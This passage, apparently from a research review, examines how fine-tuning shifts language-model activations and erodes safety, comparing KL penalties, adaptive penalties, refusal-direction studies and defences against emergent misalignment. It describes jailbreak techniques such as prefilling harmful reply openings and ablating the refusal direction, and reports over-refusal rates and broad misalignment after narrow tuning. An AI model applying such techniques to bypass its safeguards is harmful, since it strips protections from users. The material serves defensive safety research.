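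The penalty also undid beneficial changes, because it discourages any departure from the reference model, including improvements. If SFT happens to make a model less sycophantic, a strong KL penalty will tend to restore some of the sycophancy. A KL penalty is therefore unlikely to help a developer correct a fault in the starting model.

Part of the reduction in behavioural shift could also come from the model learning less. A model that barely changes will keep its old behaviour and its old maths score, so task performance should be measured at each β. The sweep results include only the behavioural shifts, not maths or programming scores, so they don't show how much the stronger penalty limited learning on those tasks.

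The KL-penalty sweep may also have covered the easier cases. SFT's mean shift on individual tests was 8.76 points across all four models but only 4.68 in the two in the sweep. If both figures cover the same tests, the other two models averaged about 13 points or more. How a KL penalty affects models that SFT changes that much remains unknown.

The published averages also don't show whether SFT with β = 0.5 drifts more than GRPO. The SFT average of 2.29 points comes from two models and individual tests, while the GRPO average of 1.53 comes from four models and combined scores. Elcock and colleagues conclude that GRPO preserved behaviour better, but establishing that would require comparing the methods on the same models and tests, with matched learning rates.

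### Varying the penalty with estimated risk

A fixed KL weight treats a harmless recipe and a bomb-making guide in the training data alike. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, proposed increasing the weight when training examples look dangerous. For each example or batch, a "safety critic" produces a risk score s between 0 and 1, which sets both parts of the loss:

L = (1 − β) · L_SFT + β · E[D(π ‖ π_ref)]

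β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

The critic has two versions. One is a logistic regression that reads the reference model's activations at the last token of the prompt and predicts whether the response will be harmful. The other is a separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, which grades responses from 1 to 5. Neither has to run after training.

Suppose β_min is 0.1, β_max is 0.9, and a training example begins with "Sure". The reference model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1 and "Sorry" 0.9. With a risk score of 0.05, β is 0.14 and the loss is lowest when "Sure" has a probability of about 0.98, so the model would learn the example almost completely. With a risk score of 0.95, β is 0.86 and the loss is lowest at a probability of only 0.20, so the model would largely ignore the example.

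Goel and colleagues used LoRA to tune five instruction-tuned Phi, Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment they trained on 300 harmful examples from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions. In another they mixed 1% to 9% harmful examples into Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions that also weakened refusals in the study by Qi and colleagues. They mainly compared their method with constrained SFT, an earlier method that restrains the first few tokens of each response more than the rest. The table averages the published results over the five models and, for the mixed data, over the five proportions. Attack success is the share of harmful test instructions that the model followed.

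| Training method | Attack success after harmful data | Attack success after mixed data | Alpaca win rate after mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 96.9% | 83.2% | 71% |
| Constrained SFT | 8.8% | 7.4% | 68% |
| Adaptive penalty | 5.4% | 3.9% | 69% |

Attack success averaged 3.9% before training, so the adaptive penalty kept the models close to their original level of safety. It also lowered the win rate on ordinary instructions by about two points.

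The adaptive penalty's advantage over constrained SFT is less certain. For the two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, 14 of the 15 mixed-data results for the adaptive penalty are exactly 4.00 points lower than the corresponding results for constrained SFT. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to differ by the same amount so often, so the advantage needs independent confirmation. The main comparison also has no run with a fixed KL penalty, which would help show how much of the benefit comes from varying β.

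HEx-PHI contains 300 instructions, the same number as the harmful training examples, so the training data probably included the test instructions. The critic would then have strengthened the penalty on the test prompts themselves. Strengthening the penalty this way is a realistic defence against someone who slips harmful data into a fine-tuning job, but the test does not show that the protection would extend to other harmful requests.

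The method would probably do little for the models that Elcock and colleagues trained on maths problems. A critic would rate those problems as harmless, so β would stay near its minimum even while training weakened refusals as a side effect. Goel and colleagues used activations to estimate risk but judged the outcome by the models' answers, so their results don't show how far the activations moved.

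### Concept separation and behaviour

Elcock and colleagues examined activations for seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. They used contrasting prompts for refusal and pairs of similar texts with opposite continuations for the other six, such as one that flatters the user's opinion and one that does not. They calculated each concept's separation ratio, which falls below 1 when the average activations of the two sides move closer together.

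SFT brought the two averages closer together for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, whose behavioural scores also changed substantially. Stereotyping and coordination stayed comparatively stable. After GRPO, most ratios remained near 1.

They then compared each concept's change in separation with the change in the corresponding behaviour.

| Concept | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
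|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotyping | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

All seven correlations remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The change in separation accounts for about 90% of the variance in the change in power-seeking answers and 32% of the variance in the change in coordination answers.

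Two correlations are negative, and neither explanation that Elcock and colleagues suggest fully accounts for this. The first is that the measured direction might represent the absence of a behaviour. But the separation ratio uses only the length of the difference between the averages, which stays the same if the two groups swap labels. The second is that some behavioural scores run in the opposite direction. But coordination, power-seeking and sycophancy are all scored as rates that should be low, and coordination has a positive correlation while the other two have negative ones. Someone monitoring a new concept would therefore not know in advance whether a falling ratio meant better or worse behaviour.

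Each concept's correlation also rests on only about 20 checkpoints, judging by the widths of the confidence intervals. There were eight plain SFT runs, eight GRPO runs and twelve KL-penalised runs, so the 20 checkpoints must either mix training methods or include several from the same run. If they include several from one run, the true intervals would be wider, because those checkpoints share most of their training and are not independent.

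Pooling results from different training methods can create a correlation. Suppose half the points come from GRPO and cluster near zero change on both measures, while the other half come from SFT and cluster further away. If the clusters' centres are four within-cluster standard deviations apart on each measure, the overall correlation is 0.80 even if the two measures are unrelated within each cluster. Pooling models could have the same effect if one model changes more than the others on both measures. The results do support the claim that training methods that change behaviour more also tend to change concept separation more. Showing that separation can predict which of several SFT runs has lost its refusals would require the correlation to hold within one model and one method.

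### Activations kept moving while behaviour recovered

Total movement of the activations can be a poor guide to changes in any particular behaviour. During SFT, the activations kept moving away from their starting point even while sycophancy partly recovered. Elcock and colleagues do not report the size of this continued movement.

The two findings can both be true. Suppose that at an early checkpoint an activation has moved 2 units along a direction that makes the model more sycophantic. By the end of training, it has returned to 1 unit along that direction but has also moved 4 units at right angles to it as the model learned to solve maths problems. Its total distance from its starting point has grown from 2 to √17, or about 4.1, while the sycophantic part has halved. Alternatively, the activation may never have moved back, and later layers may have changed so that the same movement had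 less effect on the answer.

Elcock and colleagues favour a related explanation, in which early SFT updates disturb many shared weights and later updates become more specific to the task. Tracking the projection onto each concept direction during training would help test this explanation.

Some behaviours never recovered. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions about format and content, Qwen2.5-3B had lost 7.39 points by the first checkpoint of its maths training and 11.83 by the last. More than 60% of the final loss had already occurred by that first checkpoint, which limits how much of it a developer could prevent by stopping early. Under GRPO, behavioural scores mostly stayed near their starting values throughout.

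### Reinforcement learning after mid-training

The highest similarity figures for reinforcement learning come from Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. They studied mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text. They mid-trained base models on about 27 billion tokens of maths, code, science and general text, then applied GRPO.

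The reported linear CKA between the mid-trained checkpoint (not the pretrained base) and the same model after reinforcement learning is above 0.998 at every layer. The table gives each model's lowest CKA on GSM8K prompts and its accuracy on 200 separate maths problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Lowest CKA | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
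| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

The lowest of these values corresponds to an angle of only about 2 degrees. Mid-training lowered CKA to about 0.41 in one layer of Nemotron-H, which corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees.

That contrast does not show that reinforcement learning protects activations better than supervised training. Mid-training had a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and ran for 25,000 steps, while reinforcement learning began at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and ran for 1,000. In Granite, mid-training changed the weights by about 17.5% of their norm and reinforcement learning by 0.03%. One would expect high similarity after such a small change, whatever the loss. Runwal and colleagues did not run a matching SFT stage from the mid-trained checkpoints.

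Their GRPO objective also had a KL term, with a coefficient of 0.05. Unusually, a "soft update" gradually moved the reference model towards the model being trained, so the penalty limited the rate of output drift more than the total drift from the starting model.

CKA may also have missed some movement. Runwal and colleagues averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and used only 200 prompts of each type, which can inflate standard CKA. Inflation is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the same procedure gave much lower values for mid-training. CKA also ignores any shift common to all prompts. The prompts came from Wikipedia, general web text and school maths, and none of these sets was designed to test how the models represent harmful requests.

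Llama's maths accuracy rose by more than 21 points while CKA stayed above 0.999, so behaviour can change in important ways with little effect on CKA. A loss of refusals might also have little effect on it.

### How far KL penalties restrained activations

The most direct evidence comes from Elcock and colleagues, who measured the refusal separation ratio in Qwen2.5-3B after maths training. The ratio rose from 0.87 at a KL weight of 0.05 to 0.92 at higher weights, which reduced compression from 0.13 to 0.08, or by about two-fifths. The lower ratio already includes the effect of a weak penalty, so the difference from plain SFT could be larger.

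The penalty only partly limited the drift. If the figure of 0.92 applies to penalty strengths of both 0.1 and 0.5, as the wording suggests, making the penalty five times stronger did not recover any more of the refusal separation. Over the same range, the mean behavioural shift in the two models fell from 3.80 to 2.29 points. A strong output penalty may therefore stabilise answers more than the activations behind them, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one concept in one model, with a single run at each setting.

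The separation ratio does not detect rotations or shared shifts, so a stronger case for KL penalties would require measuring the distance between activations directly, at each KL weight, on harmful prompts as well as on maths.

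## Where safety training acts and what later tuning undoes

Many of the models described so far had already learned to refuse harmful requests before the experiments began. Researchers need to know what safety training changed in these models before they can tell which later shifts in the activations endanger those refusals.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) argued that refusals depend on one direction in the residual stream. This refusal direction, r, is a concept direction, computed as the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate, and the researcher keeps the one that works best. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) followed this procedure for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 11 was best in all three, but the best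 token position was fourth from the end in the pretrained version, second from the end after SFT, and last in Meta's Instruct version.

Two interventions test whether the direction r affects behaviour. If it does, adding a multiple of r to the activations should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction should make it comply with harmful ones. Removal replaces each activation h with h − (h · u)u, where u is r scaled to length 1.

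The pretrained model already has a direction that can induce refusal. Adding it to the activations of the SFT version made that version refuse 85% of inputs, a higher rate than in the pretrained model. It worked less well in the Instruct version, whose training also included DPO. Safety training may therefore build partly on a distinction the model learned in pretraining.

The extraction method can't fully separate harmfulness from refusal. In a model that refuses, the two groups of prompts differ both in content and in the reply the model is about to give, and r combines these differences. Later studies argue that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that refusal involves several directions.

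### SFT, reasoning and ORPO compared

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether the training objective changes the refusal direction. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with SFT, with ORPO, and with a variant of SFT that uses examples with reasoning about the request's safety before the answer. They describe all three starting models as base models, but Qwen3-8B was probably already a chat model, since it has a thinking mode.

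In the table, "harmful answers" is the share of 420 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully. Most of these prompts were disguised with jailbreak templates. "Needless refusals" is the share of 250 harmless prompts, written to sound dangerous, that the model refused.

| Model | Measure | Before | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Harmful answers | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
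| Llama | Needless refusals | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | Harmful answers | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma | Needless refusals | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | Harmful answers | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen | Needless refusals | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues extracted a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Every training objective rotated the direction away from its position in the starting model. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.80 to 0.72, though they were still far more similar than two random directions would be.

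Similar directions still led to different behaviour. On a separate set of 2,000 jailbreak prompts, Gemma gave harmful answers to 44.2% after SFT and 3.4% after ORPO.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the objective and state that they held the training data fixed. But the two SFT variants used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 safety prompts and apparently no ordinary instructions. Nearly three times as much safety data could explain much of ORPO's stronger refusal. The comparison also includes no reruns with different seeds, so we don't know how much the directions from two SFT runs would differ. In Qwen, resampling the test prompts alone gave directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.7 to 0.8 in some early and middle layers.

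The result for reasoning may have a simpler explanation. After this training, Gemma and Qwen began their replies with a block of reasoning whether or not the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, the model is therefore about to write the same opening in both cases, and it makes its decision later. If the researchers measured the direction at the end of the prompt, as is usual, it should look different. Llama wrote out its reasoning less consistently, so this may not explain its result.

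Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers that act on the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. They replaced one layer's activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a harmless one, then measured how far the score for refusal relative to compliance moved towards its value on the harmless prompt. The effect was largest in late layers for every training objective.

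Adding the refusal direction reduced harmful answers more in the layers where it was longest relative to the activations than in the layers with the largest patching effects. In Gemma trained with reasoning, adding it at layers 22–26 cut harmful answers from 36.0% to 17.2%, while adding it at the layers with the largest patching effects cut them only from 38.0% to 32.8%. In Qwen after SFT, adding it at the more effective layers cut harmful answers from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions also fell from 59% to 30%. Moving activations along the refusal direction can therefore affect more than refusals, depending on the layer and the model.

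### Early layers and unrelated features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) reported that safety training disturbs early layers more than other kinds of training do. Chopra used supervised fine-tuning to train all the weights of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small chat model with 26 layers, on four tasks. The safety task used 2,000 examples of refusals. Chopra compared activations before and after training, both directly and through the features of a sparse autoencoder.

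| Training task | Activation cosine, layer 7 | Activation cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 7 | Feature cosine, layer 22 | Flipped features, layer 7 | Flipped features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence reasoning | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 | 10 | 10 |
| School maths | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 | 10 | 20 |
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 | 30 | 10 |
| Tool calling (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 | 10 | 50 |

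The cosines do not support the claim about early layers. Safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, which matches the late-layer change other researchers found under general SFT. It also changed layer 7 slightly less than training on maths or sentence reasoning did.

The claim depends on the flipped features in the last two columns. Chopra split the change in activations into its main directions, added each direction to the starting model's activations, and counted the features that switched on or off. For each direction that flipped an unusually large number of features, Chopra listed the ten that flipped most often. The counts are therefore ten times the number of such directions, and "30 against 10" means three directions against one.

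Even the three unusual directions may be an artefact of the selection method. A direction counted as unusual if its number of flips was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and if none qualified, the analysis took the top five. The analysis kept only enough directions to explain 90% of the change, and in layer 7 of the safety model the first explained 89%, so it may well have kept just three. None of three numbers can be more than 1.41 standard deviations above their average, so in that case no direction would have qualified and the fallback rule would have included all three.

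Chopra also found that training disturbed features with no obvious link to the task. After training on sentence reasoning, four of the ten flipped features in layer 22 were about computer code. After safety training, only two of the 40 flipped features across both layers had a safety label. The counts are small, and the labels came from a language model reading automatic descriptions. Without a comparison to movements of the same size in random directions, we can't tell whether training disturbs unrelated features more than any other movement would.

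### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, they calculated the KL divergence between the pretrained and chat versions' predictions at each token of the same harmful answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. This measures drift in the models' outputs and doesn't show which layers changed.

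A few opening words can make even a pretrained model appear safe. Pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful openings had the opposite effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which normally answered almost none of these requests. It gave harmful answers to 42% when the experimenters supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57% when they supplied the first forty.

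These two results explain how safety training can be shallow. A model that has learned to write "I cannot" will complete the refusal using what it learned in pretraining. Ordinary training examples never show a reply that begins harmfully and then stops, so the model gets little training in recovering from a harmful start. When Qi and colleagues added 256 examples of such replies, the success rate of the forty-token attack fell from 57% to 4.5%.

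Chopra's result is compatible with that of Qi and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Chopra compared layers and averaged over positions, which would blur a change confined to the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues compared positions and looked only at the final probabilities. A change in layer 7 at the end of the prompt could make "I cannot" the likely opening. Chopra also started with a chat model, while Qi and colleagues compared pretrained and chat versions, whose differences include the effects of all the chat model's instruction training. Even so, the evidence for an effect in early layers is weak, while there is strong evidence for one on the first tokens of a reply.

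Later tuning appears to act on the same few tokens. Qi and colleagues modified SFT so that each token's update carries the weight

w = 2σ(−β · log[π(y_t) / π_start(y_t)])

where π_start is the starting model. The weight is 1 at first and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. Once its probability has grown by a factor of e (about 2.7), the weight is 0.95 with β = 0.1 but 0.24 with β = 2. They used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

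Plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the modified loss, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. On database queries, the rate was 15.4% after plain SFT and 3.2% with the modified loss. On school maths, plain SFT raised the rate only to 3.3%. The modified loss lowered that to 2.0%, but it also reduced maths accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma barely lost any safety under plain SFT on these three datasets, so the starting model matters as well.

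### Preference losses as estimates of a divergence

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why safety training separates harmful from harmless prompts inside a model. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, they argue that many preference losses estimate how different the good responses in a dataset are from the bad ones.

The argument is easiest to follow for KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Let s be the model's score for a response, between 0 and 1, which rises as the response becomes more likely relative to the reference model. The KTO loss is

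L = E_good[1 − s] + E_bad[s] = 1 − (E_good[s] − E_bad[s])

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in average value that any function with values between 0 and 1 can have across them. A sufficiently flexible model that minimises L therefore reaches a loss of 1 minus this distance. Suppose that, for harmful requests, 95% of good responses and 5% of bad ones begin with "Sorry", and the rest begin with "Sure". For the first word alone, the distance is 0.9, so the lowest possible loss is 0.1.

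Haldar and colleagues prove a similar exact result for another method, BCO, with a different divergence. For DPO, they prove only that the loss is at least some positive constant times the negative of the distance. Since the DPO loss is never negative, this bound holds for any model and so gives no information about DPO.

In Haldar and colleagues' set-up, the good and bad sets contain the same prompts, so the divergence comes entirely from the responses and does not by itself explain why prompts separate. Prompts separate because the model has to refuse some and answer others, which it cannot do if their final activations are identical. Haldar and colleagues argue that the separation should be larger when the data also mark refusals of harmless prompts as bad, whereas in ordinary preference data both responses to a harmless prompt usually comply.

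Their experimental results match these predictions. Every method they tried separated the two kinds of prompt visibly more than the untrained base model did, and the distance between the groups was a statistically significant indicator of resistance to jailbreaks. Training on data with refusals of harmless prompts increased both separation and resistance. But one would expect any training that teaches a model when to refuse to have this effect. The theorem doesn't cover SFT, yet SFT produced a clear peak in the length of the refusal direction in the Llama and Qwen models studied by Nguyen and colleagues, as ORPO did. The opening illustration by Haldar and colleagues is also poor evidence, because it compares a Qwen base model with a Llama chat model, and the two families may differ for other reasons.

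### Harmless tuning of guard models

If safety training separates harmful from harmless prompts, later tuning could undo that separation. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested for this in three guard models, classifiers that screen requests before they reach a chat model. They tuned each with LoRA on 2,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table gives results for the last layer.

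| | Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | LlamaGuard-3-8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals before tuning | 85% | 5% | 35% |
| Refusals after tuning | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Movement within the safety subspace | 48.6 | 46.0 | 17.2 |
| Share of total movement | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Cosine with starting activations | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Distance between groups before | 12.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Distance between groups after | 0.0 | 10.0 | 7.9 |

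Granite Guardian is the most striking case, but its drift was large. Its activations moved within the subspace by four times the original distance between harmful and harmless prompts, and ended at right angles to where they began. None of its 20 test replies was a recognisable refusal or a harmful answer, so the model may have stopped working altogether rather than lost only its ability to refuse.

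The refusal rates are also hard to interpret because Hossain and colleagues searched the replies for refusal phrases, but guard models are built to classify requests. By this measure, LlamaGuard refused only one prompt in 20 before tuning and three in 20 afterwards.

The 77% figure depends on how the safety subspace was defined. The method takes activations on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and subtracts each group's average. It then adds 32 enlarged copies of the difference between the two averages and keeps the 32 directions along which the combined set varies most. One of these should be close to a refusal direction. The others mostly capture how prompts differ within each group, for example in topic or length. Because some prompts were repeated, only 38 harmful and 20 harmless ones were distinct, so the combined set varied along at most 57 directions.

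A high share is therefore unsurprising when every activation ends up in nearly the same place, because removing the differences between prompts is itself movement within this subspace. The 0.77 figure is also a ratio of lengths, and it falls to about 0.59 when measured in squared distance, which adds up across directions. For LlamaGuard and WildGuard, which have 4,096 dimensions, movement in a random direction would give a ratio of about 0.09, so tuning did move activations along these directions more than chance would. Comparing these directions with 32 taken from harmless prompts alone would show whether the effect is specific to safety.

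WildGuard is more informative because its activations moved the least of the three models, yet it still became less safe. Its failure rate on four sets of harmful prompts rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, and its two groups of activations moved closer together. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of these groups predicts safety better than how far the activations moved. That is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

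### When protective methods fail

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that some defences make tuning on harmless data more dangerous. It measured how often attacks succeeded against a safety-trained language model after tuning on harmless medical and financial data. Before tuning, 4.5% of attacks succeeded.

| Method | After medical data | After financial data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 14% | 81% |
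| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |

Only Vaccine did worse than plain SFT on both datasets. SAP did worse only on medical data, and RepNoise only on financial data. EWC, which limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier training, did slightly better than plain SFT on both.

The proposed explanation is that Vaccine and SAP need harmful examples to work as intended. Vaccine disturbs the model's embeddings in the direction that most increases the training loss, so that the model learns to withstand the disturbance. When the data is harmless, there is no reason for that direction to correspond to an attack, and the paper argues that the disturbance pushed the model towards harmful behaviour. SAP relies on a classifier trained to detect harmful content. The classifier never responds to harmless data, so SAP's adjustments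 have no meaningful direction.

This study measured whole layers with CKA and did not isolate a safety subspace. Average CKA stayed above 0.988. The largest changes were in layers 28–32 for financial data and layers 18–22 for medical data, and they occurred mostly within the first 250 steps. The paper concludes that the failure lies in the outputs, not the representations, but a high CKA does not rule out damage to the activations that control refusal.

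### How a small movement can remove refusals

Suppose a model's activations have length 100 in 4,096 dimensions. Along the refusal direction, activations for harmful prompts are at +3 and those for harmless prompts are at −3, and later layers produce a refusal whenever the value is above zero. If fine-tuning then shifts every activation by −4 in this direction, harmful prompts end up at −1 and the model answers them.

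Most general measures show almost no change. The activations have moved by 4% of their length, and the cosine with their old positions is 0.999. CKA and the separation ratio are both exactly 1 because the activations for all the prompts moved together. A movement of 30 units in a direction that later layers ignore would look far more serious but would not remove any refusals.

Such a loss of refusals is unlikely to happen by chance. Typically, only about 1/64 of a random movement's length would lie along the refusal direction, so the movement would have to be about 256 units long to cause the same loss. Something in harmless training must push the activations in the direction that reduces refusals.

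The opening words of the training examples are a likely cause of the lost refusals. A set of summaries or database queries contains no refusals, so a general shift towards answering lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, and no example counteracts the shift. Experiments by Qi and colleagues fit this account, since restraining the first five tokens preserved most of Llama's refusals. The earlier finding by Minder and colleagues that narrow tuning shifts activations even on unrelated text also fits.

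None of these studies measured how far harmless tuning moved a chat model along its original refusal direction, so the explanation remains a hypothesis, though it would be easy to test. If a common shift removed the refusals, adding the same amount of the refusal direction back to the tuned model's activations should restore the refusals without retraining. If it did not, the more likely cause would be a change in the later layers that use the direction.

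## Penalties placed on activations themselves

A feature penalty is a loss term that grows as a model's activations move away from those of the starting model. It restrains representation drift directly, whereas a KL penalty does so only through the model's outputs. Developers can apply a feature penalty to whole activations or to chosen directions, and compute it on the training data or on separate prompts. In one language model, a penalty on whole activations did almost nothing to prevent emergent misalignment. A penalty on one direction per layer reduced harmful answers in two models, but many of one model's replies became repetitive loops.

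### The LDIFS loss

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed a feature penalty called LDIFS, short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space". They worked with image models, mainly CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Tuning CLIP on one kind of image made it worse at recognising others. The LDIFS loss is

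L = L_task + λ · (1/N) Σ ‖b_i − a_i‖²

where a_i and b_i are the activations of the starting model and the current model on training example i. Each vector joins together activations from several layers, because holding only the last layer did little to reduce forgetting.

Mukhoti and colleagues measured forgetting by training a simple classifier on the model's features for each of several other image datasets, before and after tuning. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. The weight penalty limits the distance between old and new weights rather than between old and new activations.

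| Method | Accuracy on satellite images | Change on other datasets | Accuracy on house numbers | Change on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | 98.87% | −3.75 | 97.50% | −8.73 |
| Weight penalty | 98.20% | −0.85 | 96.54% | −2.11 |
| LDIFS | 98.22% | +1.32 | 96.95% | −0.29 |

LDIFS prevented nearly all the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by about half a point. The penalty used only the training images, but activations on other datasets also stayed close to their starting values.

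LDIFS penalizes some changes in activations that a KL penalty does not, such as a vector that one layer adds and a later layer subtracts. But it does not directly limit changes in the layers it skips or in the unembedding matrix, and either could change the output.

The two penalties also differ in memory use. A KL penalty compares probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, or 152,064 numbers per position in Qwen2.5-7B. LDIFS on every fifth layer of that model compares roughly 20,000 activations per position. Both penalties need the starting model's values on the same text. With LoRA, these can be computed by switching off the trained adapter, so no second copy of the model is needed.

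### Defences against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested whether LDIFS and four other methods could prevent it (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026). They used LoRA to tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, on 5,400 examples from each of four datasets. One contained insecure code, and the others subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice.

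The experimenters applied both the KL penalty (weight 0.1) and LDIFS (weight 1) to the training examples. For steering, they added a persona direction for "evil" to the activations at layer 20 during training. They computed this direction from the model's answers under evil and helpful instructions. If the data would push an activation 4 units along this direction and the experimenters add 5, the weights need to move it only 1 unit back. Removing the added vector after training then leaves the activation 1 unit further from "evil" than it began.

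During training, inoculation prompting instructed the model to be evil and malicious. The last method mixed in 5% ordinary chat data, chosen either at random or by a scoring rule. The rule favoured examples on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the starting model, and a filter removed refusals.

GPT-4o-mini graded answers to 24 open-ended prompts unrelated to the training data. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Kaczér and colleagues also measured how often the model gave bad answers within the trained domain. They wanted this rate to stay high, because a fine-tuning service should let customers teach a narrow behaviour without changing the whole model. The last two columns average over the four datasets.

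| Method | Misaligned, code | Misaligned, legal | Misaligned, medical | Misaligned, security | Bad answers in trained domain | Incoherent answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 3.6% | 26.8% | 20.2% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Steering | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
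| Inoculation prompting | 1.9% | 16.5% | 9.8% | 17.9% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Random chat data | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected chat data | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Each score comes from a single run, but the main differences are large. Selected chat data removed about 95% of the misalignment without reducing what the model learned in the trained domain. Steering removed slightly more but interfered with learning on the three advice datasets. This interference was greater in Qwen2.5-32B, where steering cut bad answers in the trained domain from an average of 44% to 13%.

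LDIFS left average misalignment at 18.8%, the same as plain SFT. Kaczér and colleagues omit LDIFS from their opening summary table, but their appendix gives results for five weights from 0.01 to 1. Average misalignment stayed between 18.6% and 19.9% across these weights, whereas raising the KL weight over the same range cut it from 14.9% to almost zero.

The penalty affected neither wanted nor unwanted learning at any weight, so it was probably too weak to hold the activations in place. The printed formula sums the squared movement over all tokens, selected layers and dimensions. If 200 tokens each moved by one unit at five layers, the sum would be 1,000, far larger than a typical SFT loss of about 1. The average over the 3.6 million numbers involved would be only 0.0003. The results look more consistent with an average, though a coding error could also explain them. Kaczér and colleagues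 did not report how far the activations moved, so the experiment is weak evidence against feature penalties in general.

### Why the KL penalty blocked an unfamiliar task

Kaczér and colleagues also tuned the model on harmless tasks. In one, the model simplified arithmetic expressions, first with the usual symbols and then with + meaning multiply and × meaning add. In another, it answered questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

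| Method | Ordinary arithmetic | + and × exchanged | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain SFT | 37.0% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 36.0% | 29.4% | 39.5% |
| Steering | 36.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.9% | 34.6% | 43.0% |
| Selected chat data | 37.1% | 36.1% | 40.3% |

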